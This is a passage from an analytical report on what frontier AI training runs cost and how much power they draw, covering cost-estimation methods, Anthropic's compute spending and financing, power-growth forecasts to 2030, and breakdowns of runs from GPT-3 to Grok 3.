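Electricity adds roughly $70,000, assuming 0.8 kilowatts per GPU (including its share of the server's power) and 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. This brings the amortized cost to about $0.8 million, which matches Cottier and colleagues' estimate. They put the cloud cost at $1.99 million, or $1.71 per chip-hour.

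So the same run cost $0.8 million, $2 million or $12 million. Changing its length or the size of the cluster affects the three measures differently:

| Version of the BLOOM run | Amortized | Cloud rental | Acquisition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 384 chips for 126 days | $0.8 million | $2.0 million | $11.8 million |
| 384 chips for 252 days | $1.7 million | $4.0 million | $11.8 million |
| 768 chips for 63 days | $0.8 million | $2.0 million | $23.5 million |

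Amortized cost and cloud rental rise with duration because both depend on chip-hours. Acquisition cost depends only on how many chips the developer needs at once. (With exact exponential depreciation, amortized cost would slightly less than double in the second row, because chips lose value more slowly as they age.)

The same method explains the large gap between the price of GPT-4's hardware and the cost of its training run. The hardware cost $800 million and still had about 58% of its value when training began. The 95-day run used up 8.4% of that remaining value, or $39 million, and electricity brought the total to slightly above $40 million.

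We can compare these estimates with what two developers paid. BigScience had a grant of about €3 million, and the final run used 37% of the project's energy, which suggests the run cost $1.2 million, between the amortized and cloud estimates. For OPT-175B, Meta's 2022 attempt to replicate GPT-3, the training log records 793.5 hours at about $2,500 an hour, or $1.98 million. Cottier and colleagues estimated $1.5 million by the cloud method and only $0.7 million by the amortized one. Two cases are limited evidence, but amortized cost is probably closer to the minimum a developer would pay than to what developers typically pay.

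### Chips, servers, networks and staff

Accelerators themselves make up less than half of the amortized cost of a final run. Cottier and colleagues give these averages:

| Component | Share of amortized cost |
|---|---|
| Accelerator chips | 44% |
| Rest of the server, including markup | 29% |
| Network between servers | 17% |
| Energy | 9% |

The division between hardware components is approximate. The network's share of the purchase price comes from one reference design for an H100 cluster, and the server's share comes from three comparisons of a server's price with that of its GPUs. The estimates also leave out the data center building. Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt AI data center costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to operate, and that servers account for 60% of its total cost of ownership.

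Staff are a large expense when the whole development of a model is counted. Cottier and colleagues estimated that research and engineering staff made up 29 to 49% of the development cost for each of GPT-3, OPT-175B, GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, computing hardware 47 to 64%, and energy only 2 to 6%. Excluding shares and stock options, staff made up 19 to 33%.

Gemini Ultra had the highest staff share, partly because Google's own chips were cheap and partly because its report listed 941 contributors. The number of contributors to a model is known, but the time they spent on it is mostly guesswork. For the other three models, Cottier and colleagues assumed that the typical contributor spent a fifth of full-time hours on the project.

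Between GPT-3 and GPT-4, the number of listed contributors rose from 25 to 284, and hardware costs over the whole development rose from $4 million to $90 million. Staff's share of development costs barely changed, so staff costs must have grown almost as fast as hardware costs.

### What the largest runs cost now

GPT-4 had the highest amortized training cost in the study, at $40 million, but the model is now more than three years old. Cottier and colleagues expected the record to reach about $1 billion by the start of 2027 if costs kept growing 2.4x a year.

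Industry sources have given higher figures. BOND, an investment firm, reported in 2025 that training costs often exceeded $100 million per model. It also quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who said in mid-2024 that models costing about $1 billion were already in training and that $10 billion runs could start in 2025. He didn't say which costs he was counting.

No public estimate seems to exist for the cost of any single training run in 2026, but we can roughly estimate the cost for GPT-6 Astra. The hardware in xAI's Colossus cost about $35,000 per chip, and a B300 costs about 1.38 times as much as the H200s in that cluster. If Astra's GPUs cost about the same as B300s, 100,000 of them would cost $4.8 billion. Ninety days of training on new chips would use up 8% of their value, or about $0.4 billion before electricity. Renting them for that long might cost twice as much.

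Extending the 2.4x-a-year trend from GPT-4 gives about $860 million for September 2026. That fits the range of these guesses, especially since Astra used more than 100,000 GPUs and its reinforcement learning adds to the cost. Epoch AI's newer growth rate of 3.5x a year would give $3.2 billion. Spending that much on 100,000 chips would take about two years, so the slower trend looks closer for this model.

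### Spending's share of the growth

The measured growth rates support treating spending as the largest driver. Over six years at those rates, spending grows 191-fold and compute per dollar 28-fold. A developer with a constant budget could therefore have trained a model with 28 times as much compute by the end, while compute at the frontier grew 5,300-fold.

Spending's log share is 61%, but it could be anywhere from 49% to 75% given the interval around 2.4x. If we leave out the models trained on TPUs, whose costs are the least certain, the share rises to 77%.

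The additional spending paid for larger clusters and longer runs, so these aren't separate explanations for the growth in training compute. Spending accounts for 61% of that growth, and cheaper compute accounts for the other 39%, which is still a substantial share.

The result is much less clear for acquisition cost. Longer runs raise amortized cost but don't require more hardware, so acquisition cost should grow more slowly. If amortized cost grew 2.4x a year and run length grew 1.53x, acquisition cost should have grown about 1.57x, which would account for only 32% of compute growth. Longer runs would account for another 30%, and cheaper compute would be the largest factor at 39%.

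However, the measured growth in acquisition cost is 2.5x, which gives a share of 64%. Cottier and colleagues found a similar but smaller mismatch using run-length growth of 1.2x a year, and attributed it to the different models in each sample. The share based on acquisition cost could therefore be between a third and two-thirds.

Amortized cost is the better measure for explaining the compute in one model, since developers reuse their chips. Acquisition cost is a better guide to who can afford to compete. A company with $40 million to spend on chip-hours couldn't have trained GPT-4 unless someone else had already paid $800 million for a cluster.

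### Company compute bills

A company's compute bill covers every training run, failed experiment and user request. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's compute spending was growing 4x a year and OpenAI's 3x. Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure was almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023.

Anthropic's accounts support that estimate. The company filed a prospectus in October 2026 for a planned stock market listing and amended it a week later. Its compute and infrastructure expenses for the first nine months of 2026 rose by $14.4 billion, or 329%, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*, which implies an increase from about $4.4 billion to $18.8 billion. Subtracting $8.95 billion for the first half leaves $9.8 billion for the third quarter.

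Less is public about OpenAI. Epoch AI's *New AI Companies Data Hub* puts OpenAI's 2025 cloud compute bill at more than $15 billion, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* reports that the company has committed to spend about $50 billion in 2026. That would be up to 3.3 times the 2025 amount.

Growth in spending can overstate growth in compute. According to a passage quoted by Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, Anthropic spent $5.0 billion in the third quarter on short-term compute commitments, which cost "significantly more" than its multi-year contracts. That was about half of its compute spending for the quarter. Anthropic doesn't give the price difference, but if short-term compute cost 50% more, the company could have bought the same amount of compute entirely under multi-year contracts for $8.1 billion instead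 of $9.8 billion.

Most of the bill doesn't go to serving customers. The estimates below are from Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*:

| Anthropic's compute spending | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |
| Serving paying customers, at most | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion |
| Free access, at most | $0.12 billion | $0.64 billion |
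| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion |

Training, research and internal use took at least 66% of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026, up from about 52% a year earlier. Serving customers took a smaller share, even though revenue rose 14-fold over the same period. Tom's Hardware notes that Anthropic had less compute than its customers wanted, which may have limited its spending on serving them.

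Anthropic doesn't separate training from its other internal uses, which are probably substantial. Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026, according to Financial Express.

Epoch AI has also compared Anthropic with two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. Research and development made up 60% of Anthropic's compute spending in 2025, 79% of MiniMax's in the first three quarters of that year, and 95% of Z.ai's in the first half. MiniMax and Z.ai had revenue of only $53 million and $27 million in those periods, so they had few paying users to serve. The Chinese companies' figures come from stock market filings, while Anthropic's come from press reports of projections made near the end of the year.

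Final training runs used less than half of research and development compute at the three companies for which Epoch AI had data. For earlier models, Cottier and colleagues estimate that total development compute is typically 2.2 times that of the final run, with a range of 1.2 to 4. BigScience, for example, used about 63% of BLOOM's compute on smaller versions of the model.

If Anthropic is similar, all its final runs together probably used no more than about $3 billion of compute in the first half of 2026. The company's entire compute bill was about $6.8 billion in 2025, by Epoch AI's figures, and $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026. A $10 billion run, of the kind Amodei said could start in 2025, would have been very hard to fit in, since it would have taken almost two-thirds of the bill for the two periods combined.

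### Revenue, partners and contracts

Revenue now pays for a large part of this spending. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $2.1 billion at the start of 2024, $6.5 billion at the start of 2025, $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion by August 2026. The total is somewhat inconsistent because, for sales through cloud platforms, Anthropic books the full price the customer pays and OpenAI books only its own share.

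Anthropic's revenue per dollar of compute rose from $0.40 in early 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. It then fell to about $1.73 in the third quarter, when the company bought a lot of expensive short-term compute. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that quarterly revenue growth slowed from 144% to 47% and that operating expenses of $17.5 billion exceeded revenue of $17.0 billion.

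Investors have given Anthropic far more than it has needed to cover its losses. The company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026). Its IPO could raise up to $100 billion more, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*.

AI companies usually rent data centers and chips from large cloud companies instead of buying them. *AI's compute wars* (Axios, 2026) reported that these cloud companies would spend nearly $700 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, though some of that pays for future capacity. Their budgets are limited too. In June, Epoch AI projected that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter.

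Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, and both, along with Microsoft, sell it computing power and resell its models, according to Hindustan Times. Some of the money Amazon and Google invest therefore comes back to them as cloud revenue.

Cloud companies want long contracts before they build. Anthropic has signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895.4 billion, nearly all of them for compute and infrastructure, according to Rijo. Only $70 billion of that is due within 12 months, as Boston 25 News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* reports. The largest contracts with stated amounts differ in how easily Anthropic can leave:

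| Supplier | Amount | Period | Can Anthropic leave? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom (TPU leases) | about $161.2 billion | five-year leases | only after a default |
| Google | about $121.3 billion | to July 2033 | only after a serious breach by Google |
| SpaceXAI | up to $120.5 billion | into 2029 | on 90 days' notice, from early 2027 |
| Amazon | at least $110 billion | to April 2036 | only after a serious breach by Amazon |

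These contracts give Anthropic cheaper compute, but they are also risky. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) emphasizes that Anthropic's customers can stop paying at any time, while most of its own payments are fixed. Under a long contract with a minimum payment, Anthropic owes that minimum, much like a debt, even if demand falls short of its forecast.

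### Borrowing against future payments

Anthropic announced a $50 billion infrastructure plan in November 2025, when its annualized revenue was less than $9 billion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes how lenders came to provide almost that much.

The larger part is $34.5 billion of debt for more than a gigawatt of TPU systems. Funds managed by the investment firm Apollo lead the lenders. The borrower is a company created for this deal, which buys the TPU racks and leases them to Anthropic for five years. The lease payments repay the debt, and if Anthropic stops paying, the lenders can recover money from the racks. The lenders release the funds in about 16 stages as equipment arrives, so they never lend much before they have the hardware to secure it.

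The lease effectively turns an acquisition cost into something close to an amortized cost plus interest. At the depreciation rate Cottier and colleagues used, a chip keeps 20% of its value after five years, so most of what Anthropic repays covers the chips' loss of value.

Broadcom, which supplies the TPU systems, promised to cover part of the losses on $30 billion of the debt:

| Part of the debt | Amount | Interest | Broadcom's support |
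|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | 1 percentage point above US Treasury yields | yes |
| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | yes |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | no |

Epoch AI notes that the 2.75-point difference between A2 and B is the most that Broadcom's promise could be worth to lenders, because A2 lenders also get repaid before B lenders.

The other part is about $15.2 billion of debt to build five data centers with 1.43 gigawatts of capacity for computing equipment. Separate project companies own the buildings and rent them to Fluidstack, a cloud company, which leases the capacity to Anthropic. Google covers some of the lenders' losses if Fluidstack stops paying. Even so, the debt for one of the sites, Lake Mariner, carries a 7.75% interest rate, which Epoch AI suggests may reflect the risk of construction delays and the limits of Google's support.

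Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute. Anthropic's case supports this for the near term, especially since lenders arranged much of the debt before the company's revenue surged in 2026. But lenders took only $4.5 billion of the TPU debt without a Broadcom guarantee, which suggests that AI companies still depend heavily on their suppliers' credit.

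Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone hope to extend the arrangement to more than 20 gigawatts by the end of 2028. At the same cost per gigawatt, that could require up to about $690 billion of debt. If Broadcom backed the same proportion, its guarantees would cover about $600 billion.

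## Electric power drawn by one run

The electric power drawn by the largest training runs has grown about 2.2x a year since 2018, while their compute has grown 4.2x a year. Power has grown more slowly because chips have become more efficient and runs longer.

### Estimating a run's power

Few developers publish the power their runs used, but anyone who knows the number and type of chips can estimate it:

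power = number of chips × server power per chip × overhead for cooling and power conversion

According to EPRI, the H100 chip is rated at 700 watts. A standard server with eight of them draws up to 10.2 kilowatts, or 1,275 watts per chip, because it also contains ordinary processors, fans and network equipment. The last factor is power usage effectiveness (PUE), the ratio of the whole facility's consumption to that of its computing equipment. PUE ranges from about 1.1 to 1.3 in modern AI data centers, and the table uses 1.2 as an assumed value.

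| | Per H100 | 16,384 H100s | 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips alone | 700 W | 11.5 MW | 70 MW |
| Complete servers | 1,275 W | 20.9 MW | 127.5 MW |
| Whole facility | 1,530 W | 25.1 MW | 153 MW |

The first cluster is the size of the one Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B, and the second is the size of the one xAI used for Grok 3. xAI's cluster had a peak capacity of about 150 MW, so the method works well in that case. GPT-4's cluster drew 22 MW two years earlier.

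In this estimate the GPUs account for 46% of the total. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* gives about 40% for AI data centers in general.

These are peak figures. EPRI cites an estimate that AI servers draw about 70% of their rated power on average. At that rate, the larger cluster would average 107 MW and use 231 gigawatt-hours over 90 days. The developer still has to secure enough capacity for the peak.

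Newer chips each need more power. Entries in Epoch AI's database of clusters imply about 2.4 kilowatts per GB200 GPU, including overhead. At that rate, the 100,000 GPUs used to train GPT-6 Astra would have needed about 240 MW. That is 11 times as much as GPT-4's training run needed, or growth of 2.0x a year.

### Why power grows more slowly than compute

One watt is one joule of energy per second. A run's energy use is its training compute divided by the number of useful operations the cluster gets from each joule, and its average power is that energy divided by the run's duration:

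power = training compute ÷ (operations per joule × duration)

The growth rates follow the same formula:

power growth = compute growth ÷ (efficiency growth × duration growth)

If efficiency and duration both grew 1.4x a year, power should have grown 4.2 ÷ (1.4 × 1.4) ≈ 2.1x a year. A longer run lowers power by spreading the same energy over more time, but it doesn't save energy, so energy per run grew 4.2 ÷ 1.4 = 3.0x a year.

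Measured trends are close to this result. EPRI reports that power draw has grown 2.2x a year since 2018 for models among the five largest at the time, and 2.1x a year (90% interval of 2.0x to 2.3x) over 15 years for those among the ten largest. Poleg's *Frontier training power draw*, a chart based on Epoch AI's model database, shows the record rising about twentyfold since GPT-3, which is 1.9x a year if Grok 3 set the current record.

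The agreement is partly luck, because the inputs come from different sets of models and chips. If duration grows 1.53x, the rate for the ten largest models since 2018, power grows 2.0x. If efficiency and duration each grow 1.26x, the lowest published rate for both, power grows 2.6x. The formula explains why power grows roughly half as fast as compute, but it isn't evidence that any one input is correct.

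### How fast efficiency improves

EPRI's two main estimates of efficiency growth differ because they cover different chips. Efficiency improved 40% a year (interval 30 to 60%) across nine widely used AI chips, and 26% a year (interval 23 to 29%) across a broader set of 47 GPUs from 2010 to 2023. The nine chips are probably closer to what frontier developers use, but they are a small sample for estimating a trend.

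Both rates are consistent with the longer history of computing. The energy efficiency of computers grew about 55% a year from 1950 to 2000, a trend known as Koomey's law, and about 30% a year after that.

The newest chips show how much these rates depend on number formats. Dividing the peak performance of three Nvidia chips by their rated power gives:

| Trillion FLOP/s per watt | H100 (2022) | GB300 (2025) | Rubin (2026) |
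|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| FP8 | 2.8 | 3.6 | 7.6 |

In BF16, energy efficiency improved about 5% a year from the H100 to Rubin, and Rubin is slightly less efficient than the GB300. In FP8, it improved 28% a year. A developer that moved from BF16 on H100s to FP8 on Rubin would gain 52% a year, but more than a third of that gain, in log terms, would come from Rubin's advantage over the H100 being larger in FP8 than in BF16. Developers that stay with 16-bit training will need much more power than the historical trend suggests.

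The rest of the data center offers smaller savings. According to EPRI, the industry's average PUE (total facility power divided by the power used by computing equipment) fell from 2.2 in 2010 to 1.55 in 2022, and Google reports 1.1. PUE can't fall below 1, so Google could save at most another 9%. Removing all server overhead would at most halve power use, the same saving as two or three years of normal progress in chips.

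### The forecast for 2030

In August 2025 Epoch AI and EPRI used this formula to forecast how much power the largest runs would draw. They assumed that compute would keep growing 4.2x a year while growth in duration slowed to 10 to 20%.

They averaged the 26% and 40% estimates of efficiency growth to get 33% a year. They also added a higher scenario in which a switch to 8-bit training doubles efficiency over five years, raising the rate to about 52%. Random sampling from the ranges for all three rates gave median power growth of 2.6x a year, with 80% of results between 2.2x and 2.9x.

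That would bring the largest run to 1 to 2 gigawatts (GW) by 2028 and 4 to 16 GW by 2030. Sixteen GW would be more than 1% of all US generating capacity. These projections start from the fitted trend's value of about 80 MW at the beginning of 2025. Starting from Grok 3's 150 MW would nearly double them.

The forecast has power growing faster mainly because of its assumption about duration. If runs stop getting longer, developers can build larger clusters to keep compute growing at the old rate, or let compute grow more slowly. Epoch AI says it doesn't know which will happen, and includes the historical 2.2x as a more conservative projection.

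The difference is large. Suppose efficiency grows 40% a year, and growth in duration slows from 40% to 15%:

| Developers' response | Compute growth | Cluster performance growth | Power growth | Largest run in early 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build clusters faster | 4.2x | 3.7x | 2.6x | 9.7 GW |
| Keep building at the old rate | 3.5x | 3.0x | 2.1x | 3.6 GW |

EPRI raises a similar problem with efficiency. More efficient chips reduce power use only if the developer's plans for compute stay the same, and a developer short of power would probably use the chips to do more training instead.

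Astra fits the second row better, though one run can't settle the question. The forecast implies 300 to 470 MW for a record run released in September 2026, while Astra drew an estimated 240 MW. That estimate is based on 100,000 GPUs, but Astra used at least that many, and about 125,000 would have been enough to reach the bottom of the forecast range.

### Power at whole sites

Pilz and colleagues found similar growth in leading clusters, whose power rose 2.0x a year from 2019 to early 2025. The number of chips grew 1.6x a year, so power per chip must have grown about 1.2x a year. The record-holder's power grew more slowly, at about 1.6x a year, from 13 MW for Summit in January 2019 to 280 MW for Colossus in 2025. According to a summary quoted by Human Progress, continued growth at 2.0x a year would bring the largest cluster to 9 GW in 2030, near the middle of Epoch AI and EPRI's range.

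Power at individual sites has recently grown faster. In September 2026 Epoch AI reported that the record for power at a single site had doubled every ten months since mid-2024, or 2.3x a year. Computing capacity at the largest site has grown 3.3x a year over almost the same period. The ratio of these rates implies that efficiency has grown 1.4x a year, the same as the estimate for leading chips.

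Epoch AI measures this record in IT power, which covers the computing equipment but excludes cooling. Colossus 2 is the largest site by this measure too, at 1,246 MW, according to Epoch AI's latest data. With cooling and other overhead, it would need roughly 1.5 to 1.9 GW. Epoch AI now estimates the site's computing capacity at 1.48 million H100-equivalents, up from the earlier estimate of 1.11 million.

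Only weeks earlier, on 6 November, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranked Colossus 2 second at 946 MW, behind Amazon's New Carlisle site, which Anthropic uses. Colossus 2 now leads by a factor of 1.2, but the ranking is uncertain because Epoch AI expects only 80% of its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

The table combines the latest estimates with the planned sizes in the 6 November ranking:

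| Site | IT power now | Planned IT power | Completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin | below 636 MW | 2,263 MW | 2028 |
| Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | 1,037 MW | 1,925 MW | 2028 |
| OpenAI Stargate New Mexico | below 636 MW | 1,750 MW | 2028 |
| Meta Hyperion | below 636 MW | 1,632 MW | 2028 |
| Colossus 2 | 1,246 MW | 1,531 MW | 2027 |

If the record kept doubling every ten months, it would reach about 4.3 GW by the second quarter of 2028, when Microsoft expects to finish Fairwater Wisconsin. That is almost twice the site's planned size. Epoch AI's list is incomplete and omits sites where construction hasn't started, so a larger one could still appear, but there isn't much time left to build it.

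### Why power limits the growth of clusters

A developer has to arrange power long before it trains on a new cluster. Epoch AI (2025) found that builders can finish a gigawatt-scale data center in two years or less. Planning, permits and power contracts come before construction, and training and testing come after it. Most of the sites that could host the largest runs of 2028 are therefore already under construction.

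Plans made that far ahead can prove accurate. In August 2025 EPRI listed a plan for 1.2 GW at OpenAI's site in Abilene by 2026. The site now has 824 MW of IT power, or about 1.0 to 1.2 GW including typical overhead. Anthropic predicted in 2025 that frontier runs would need networked clusters of 5 GW by 2027. That scale looks much harder to reach, because the five largest sites in the world have 4.4 GW of IT power combined and belong to five different owners.

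A site's power supply limits how many chips it can run. A site with 300 MW can run about 200,000 H100s at 1.5 kilowatts each, or 125,000 GB200s at 2.4 kilowatts each. Replacing the H100s with GB200s would reduce the number of chips by more than a third but still raise 16-bit performance by almost 60%, because each GB200 is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100. Without more power, a site's computing capacity can grow only as fast as its chips become more efficient.

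Power is scarce mainly when a large amount is needed in one place. Astra's estimated 240 MW was less than 1% of the roughly 30 GW of AI data center capacity worldwide at the end of 2025. But even the 150 MW drawn by xAI's first Memphis cluster was a lot for one city, at about 5% of the local utility's peak power. When xAI expanded the cluster, it used gas generators while it waited for a larger grid connection. Spreading a run across several connected sites would reduce the power needed at each one.

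Uptime Intelligence's *Giant data centers* (2026) reports that the largest data center projects proposed in the first half of 2026 would generate all their own power. Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana relies on three new gas plants, and EPRI lists construction there as continuing through 2030.

Such solutions can be expensive, but delay costs much more. The $4.8 billion cluster in the earlier estimate for Astra would lose about $1.3 billion of its value in its first year, while its electricity for the year would cost about $120 million at 70% of peak power and 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. A developer could pay several times the usual price for electricity and still save money if that got the cluster running a year earlier. This supports the view in a December 2025 Epoch AI newsletter that power is less of a bottleneck than many people think, though developers still have to wait for someone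 to build the supply.

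## Well-documented training runs taken apart factor by factor

Trend lines average over dozens of models, and individual developers often departed from them. Each factor's share of the compute growth between two runs can therefore be quite different from its share in the trend. Faster chips contributed the most to compute growth from GPT-3 to Llama 3.1 405B, and additional chips contributed the least. From GPT-4 to Grok 3, additional chips contributed the most.

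### The inputs

The table covers seven runs for which we know or can estimate every physical factor. D marks figures that the developer disclosed or that follow directly from its disclosures, L marks leaked or secondhand figures, and I marks figures that outsiders inferred. Peak speeds are for dense operations, in trillions of FLOP/s. The last column is the training compute divided by the compute the chips could have done at peak speed over the whole run.

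| Model | Chips | Peak per chip | Days | Training compute (FLOP) | Reported utilization | Implied utilization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 10,000 V100s (I) | 125, FP16 (I) | 14.8 (I) | 3.14 × 10²³ (D) | 20% (D) | 20% |
| PaLM (2022) | 6,144 TPU v4s (D) | 275, BF16 (D) | 64 (D) | 2.5 × 10²⁴ (D) | 46% (D) | 27% |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 25,000 A100s (L) | 312, BF16 (I) | 95 (L) | 2.1 × 10²⁵ (I) | – | 33% |
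| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 16,384 H100s (D) | 989, BF16 (D) | 78 (D) | 3.8 × 10²⁵ (D) | 38–43% (D) | 35% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 2,048 H800s (D) | 989, BF16, though trained mostly in FP8 (D) | 54 (D) | 3.3 × 10²⁴ (D) | – | 35% |
| Grok 3 (2025) | 100,000 H100s (I) | 989, BF16 (I) | 90 (I) | 3.5 × 10²⁶ (I) | – | 46% |
| Beam (2026) | 6,144 GB300s (D) | 2,250, BF16 (D) | 21.9 (D) | 3.3 × 10²⁴ (D) | 21% (D) | 13% |

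The GPT-3 row is less certain than it looks. OpenAI's paper gave the total compute and said the model trained on V100s in a Microsoft cluster, according to *Carbontracker* (2020). The other figures come from Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021), in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*, who list 10,000 chips, 24.6 trillion useful FLOP/s per chip and 14.8 days. They credit OpenAI with measuring the speed and the total, but not the number of chips or the duration. The duration is exactly what the other figures imply:

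3.14 × 10²³ ÷ (10,000 × 24.6 × 10¹²) = 1.28 million seconds = 14.8 days

So 14.8 days is probably a calculation that assumes 10,000 chips. If OpenAI used only 5,000, the run took about 30 days.

Multiplying PaLM's published chip count, training days and utilization overstates its compute by about 70%. At 46% utilization, 6,144 chips would have needed only about 37 days to do 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations, but the run lasted 64 days. Either the chips lost a lot of time, or Google used fewer of them for part of the run.

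Llama 3.1 405B passes the same test. Meta trained its 405 billion parameters on 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP by the six-operation rule. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) puts the run at 30.84 million GPU-hours, equivalent to 78 days on 16,384 GPUs. Epoch AI lists 89 days, which is compatible because Meta used only 8,192 GPUs for one stage. For example, an 89-day run with 21 days on 8,192 GPUs and 68 days on 16,384 would use almost exactly the same number of GPU-hours.

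The implied utilization of 35% is also consistent with *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, which reports 38 to 43% utilization while the cluster was running and more than 90% productive time. Together, these give an overall utilization of at least 34 to 39%. Midday heat made the chips adjust their speed, so throughput varied by 1 to 2% over the day.

Nobody has published a reliable utilization figure for GPT-4 or Grok 3, so any error in the other columns carries over into the implied value. Grok 3's 46% is the highest implied utilization in the table, which suggests that at least one of its inputs is wrong.

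The estimates for Grok 4 are even less consistent with each other. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours, based largely on vague public statements from xAI. To reach the estimated 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in that many H100-hours, the chips would have needed 57% utilization in BF16. At a more typical 40%, the total would be 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Training in FP8 could explain the difference, but xAI hasn't confirmed which format it used.

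Most closed models can't go in the table. Epoch AI estimates that Claude 3.7 Sonnet used between 1.1 × 10²⁵ and 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP, because comments from Anthropic suggest it cost a few tens of millions of dollars. It bases its estimate for Claude Opus 4 on the likely compute of smaller Claude models. Such estimates can help establish how fast total compute grew, but they don't have enough detail to split that growth into factors. For one undisclosed OpenAI run, apparently GPT-4.5, Epoch AI gives ranges of 40,000 to 100,000 H100s and 90 to 165 days. The high ends of both ranges together give 4.6 times as many chip-hours as the low ends.

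Beam is the only 2026 model here. GPT-6 Astra is far more important as a frontier run, but OpenAI hasn't published its duration, utilization or total compute.

### From GPT-3 to Llama 3.1 405B

Training compute rose 121-fold between these models, or 3.2x a year from May 2020 to July 2024. The table gives each factor's log share of that growth:

| Factor | GPT-3 | Llama 3.1 405B | Ratio | Logarithm | Share | Growth per year |
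|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 10,000 | 16,384 | 1.64x | 0.214 | 10% | 1.13x |
| Peak per chip, trillion FLOP/s | 125 | 989 | 7.91x | 0.898 | 43% | 1.65x |
| Duration, days | 14.8 | 78.4 | 5.30x | 0.724 | 35% | 1.49x |
| Utilization | 19.7% | 34.6% | 1.76x | 0.245 | 12% | 1.15x |
| Training compute, FLOP | 3.14 × 10²³ | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 121x | 2.08 | 100% | 3.2x |

The ratios multiply back to the total:

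1.64 × 7.91 × 5.30 × 1.76 ≈ 121

The split between duration and utilization depends on how we count Llama's training time. Epoch AI's figure of 89 days would raise duration's share to 37% and lower utilization's to 9%, because it treats the full cluster as present throughout. Counting only productive time and using Meta's reported utilization of about 40% would put duration at 32% and utilization at 15%. Chip performance stays at 43% and the number of chips at 10% in both cases.

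This is almost the reverse of the trend since 2018, in which additional chips contribute the most of the three main factors and faster chips the least. One reason is that OpenAI started with an exceptionally large cluster. Patterson and colleagues list several large Google language models from 2019 and 2020, and none used more than 1,024 chips. Meena, a chatbot that Google trained in December 2019, used about a third of GPT-3's compute, with a tenth as many chips running for twice as long.

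If OpenAI had instead trained GPT-3 on 1,024 V100s for the same number of chip-hours, the run would have taken 145 days. The number of chips would then have risen 16-fold by Llama 3.1, giving it a share of 58%, and duration would have fallen, giving it a share of −13%. Neither model's total compute would have changed. A negative share means that the factor fell, so the others had to make up for it.

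Chip performance has such a high share because the two models are two chip generations apart. The large cluster isn't the reason, since the share stays at 43% in this example. At the 1.41x a year found for frontier runs, peak performance would have risen only 4.2-fold in the time between the models, which would account for 30% of the same total growth. GPT-3 also used a three-year-old chip design, while Llama 3.1's was a little over two years old, so the comparison covers a longer period of chip progress than the time between the models.

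Meta also used at most 16,384 of the 24,000 GPUs in its cluster, fewer than OpenAI had reportedly used for GPT-4. Growth in the number of chips therefore looks slow partly because the first run in the pair used an unusually large cluster and the second used fewer chips than the record.

### From GPT-4 to Grok 3

Elon Musk said that Grok 3's pretraining took ten times as much compute as Grok 2's. He didn't give the number of chips, but Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk confirms that Grok 3 is coming soon* inferred from the timing that xAI used the roughly 100,000 H100s in its Colossus cluster. With the figures in the first table, the comparison with GPT-4 is:

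| Factor | GPT-4 | Grok 3 | Ratio | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 25,000 | 100,000 | 4.0x | 49% |
| Peak per chip, trillion FLOP/s | 312 | 989 | 3.2x | 41% |
| Duration, days | 95 | 90 | 0.95x | −2% |
| Utilization | 33% | 46% | 1.4x | 12% |
| Training compute, FLOP | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | 17x | 100% |

Compute grew about 4.3x a year between these models, close to the long-run trend. Adding chips contributed the most to this growth, moving from A100s to H100s contributed almost as much, and longer training contributed nothing.

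The effect of chip generations is even clearer if we start from Llama 3.1 405B instead of GPT-4. Grok 3 came out seven months after Llama 3.1 405B and used 9.2 times as much compute. The sixfold increase in chips accounts for 81% of that growth. Both runs needed fast chips, but both used H100s, so chip performance accounts for none of the growth if both runs used BF16.

### The effect of one wrong input

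If we calculate utilization from the other factors, an error in one of them shifts its share and utilization's by the same amount in opposite directions:

change in share = log of the error ÷ log of total growth

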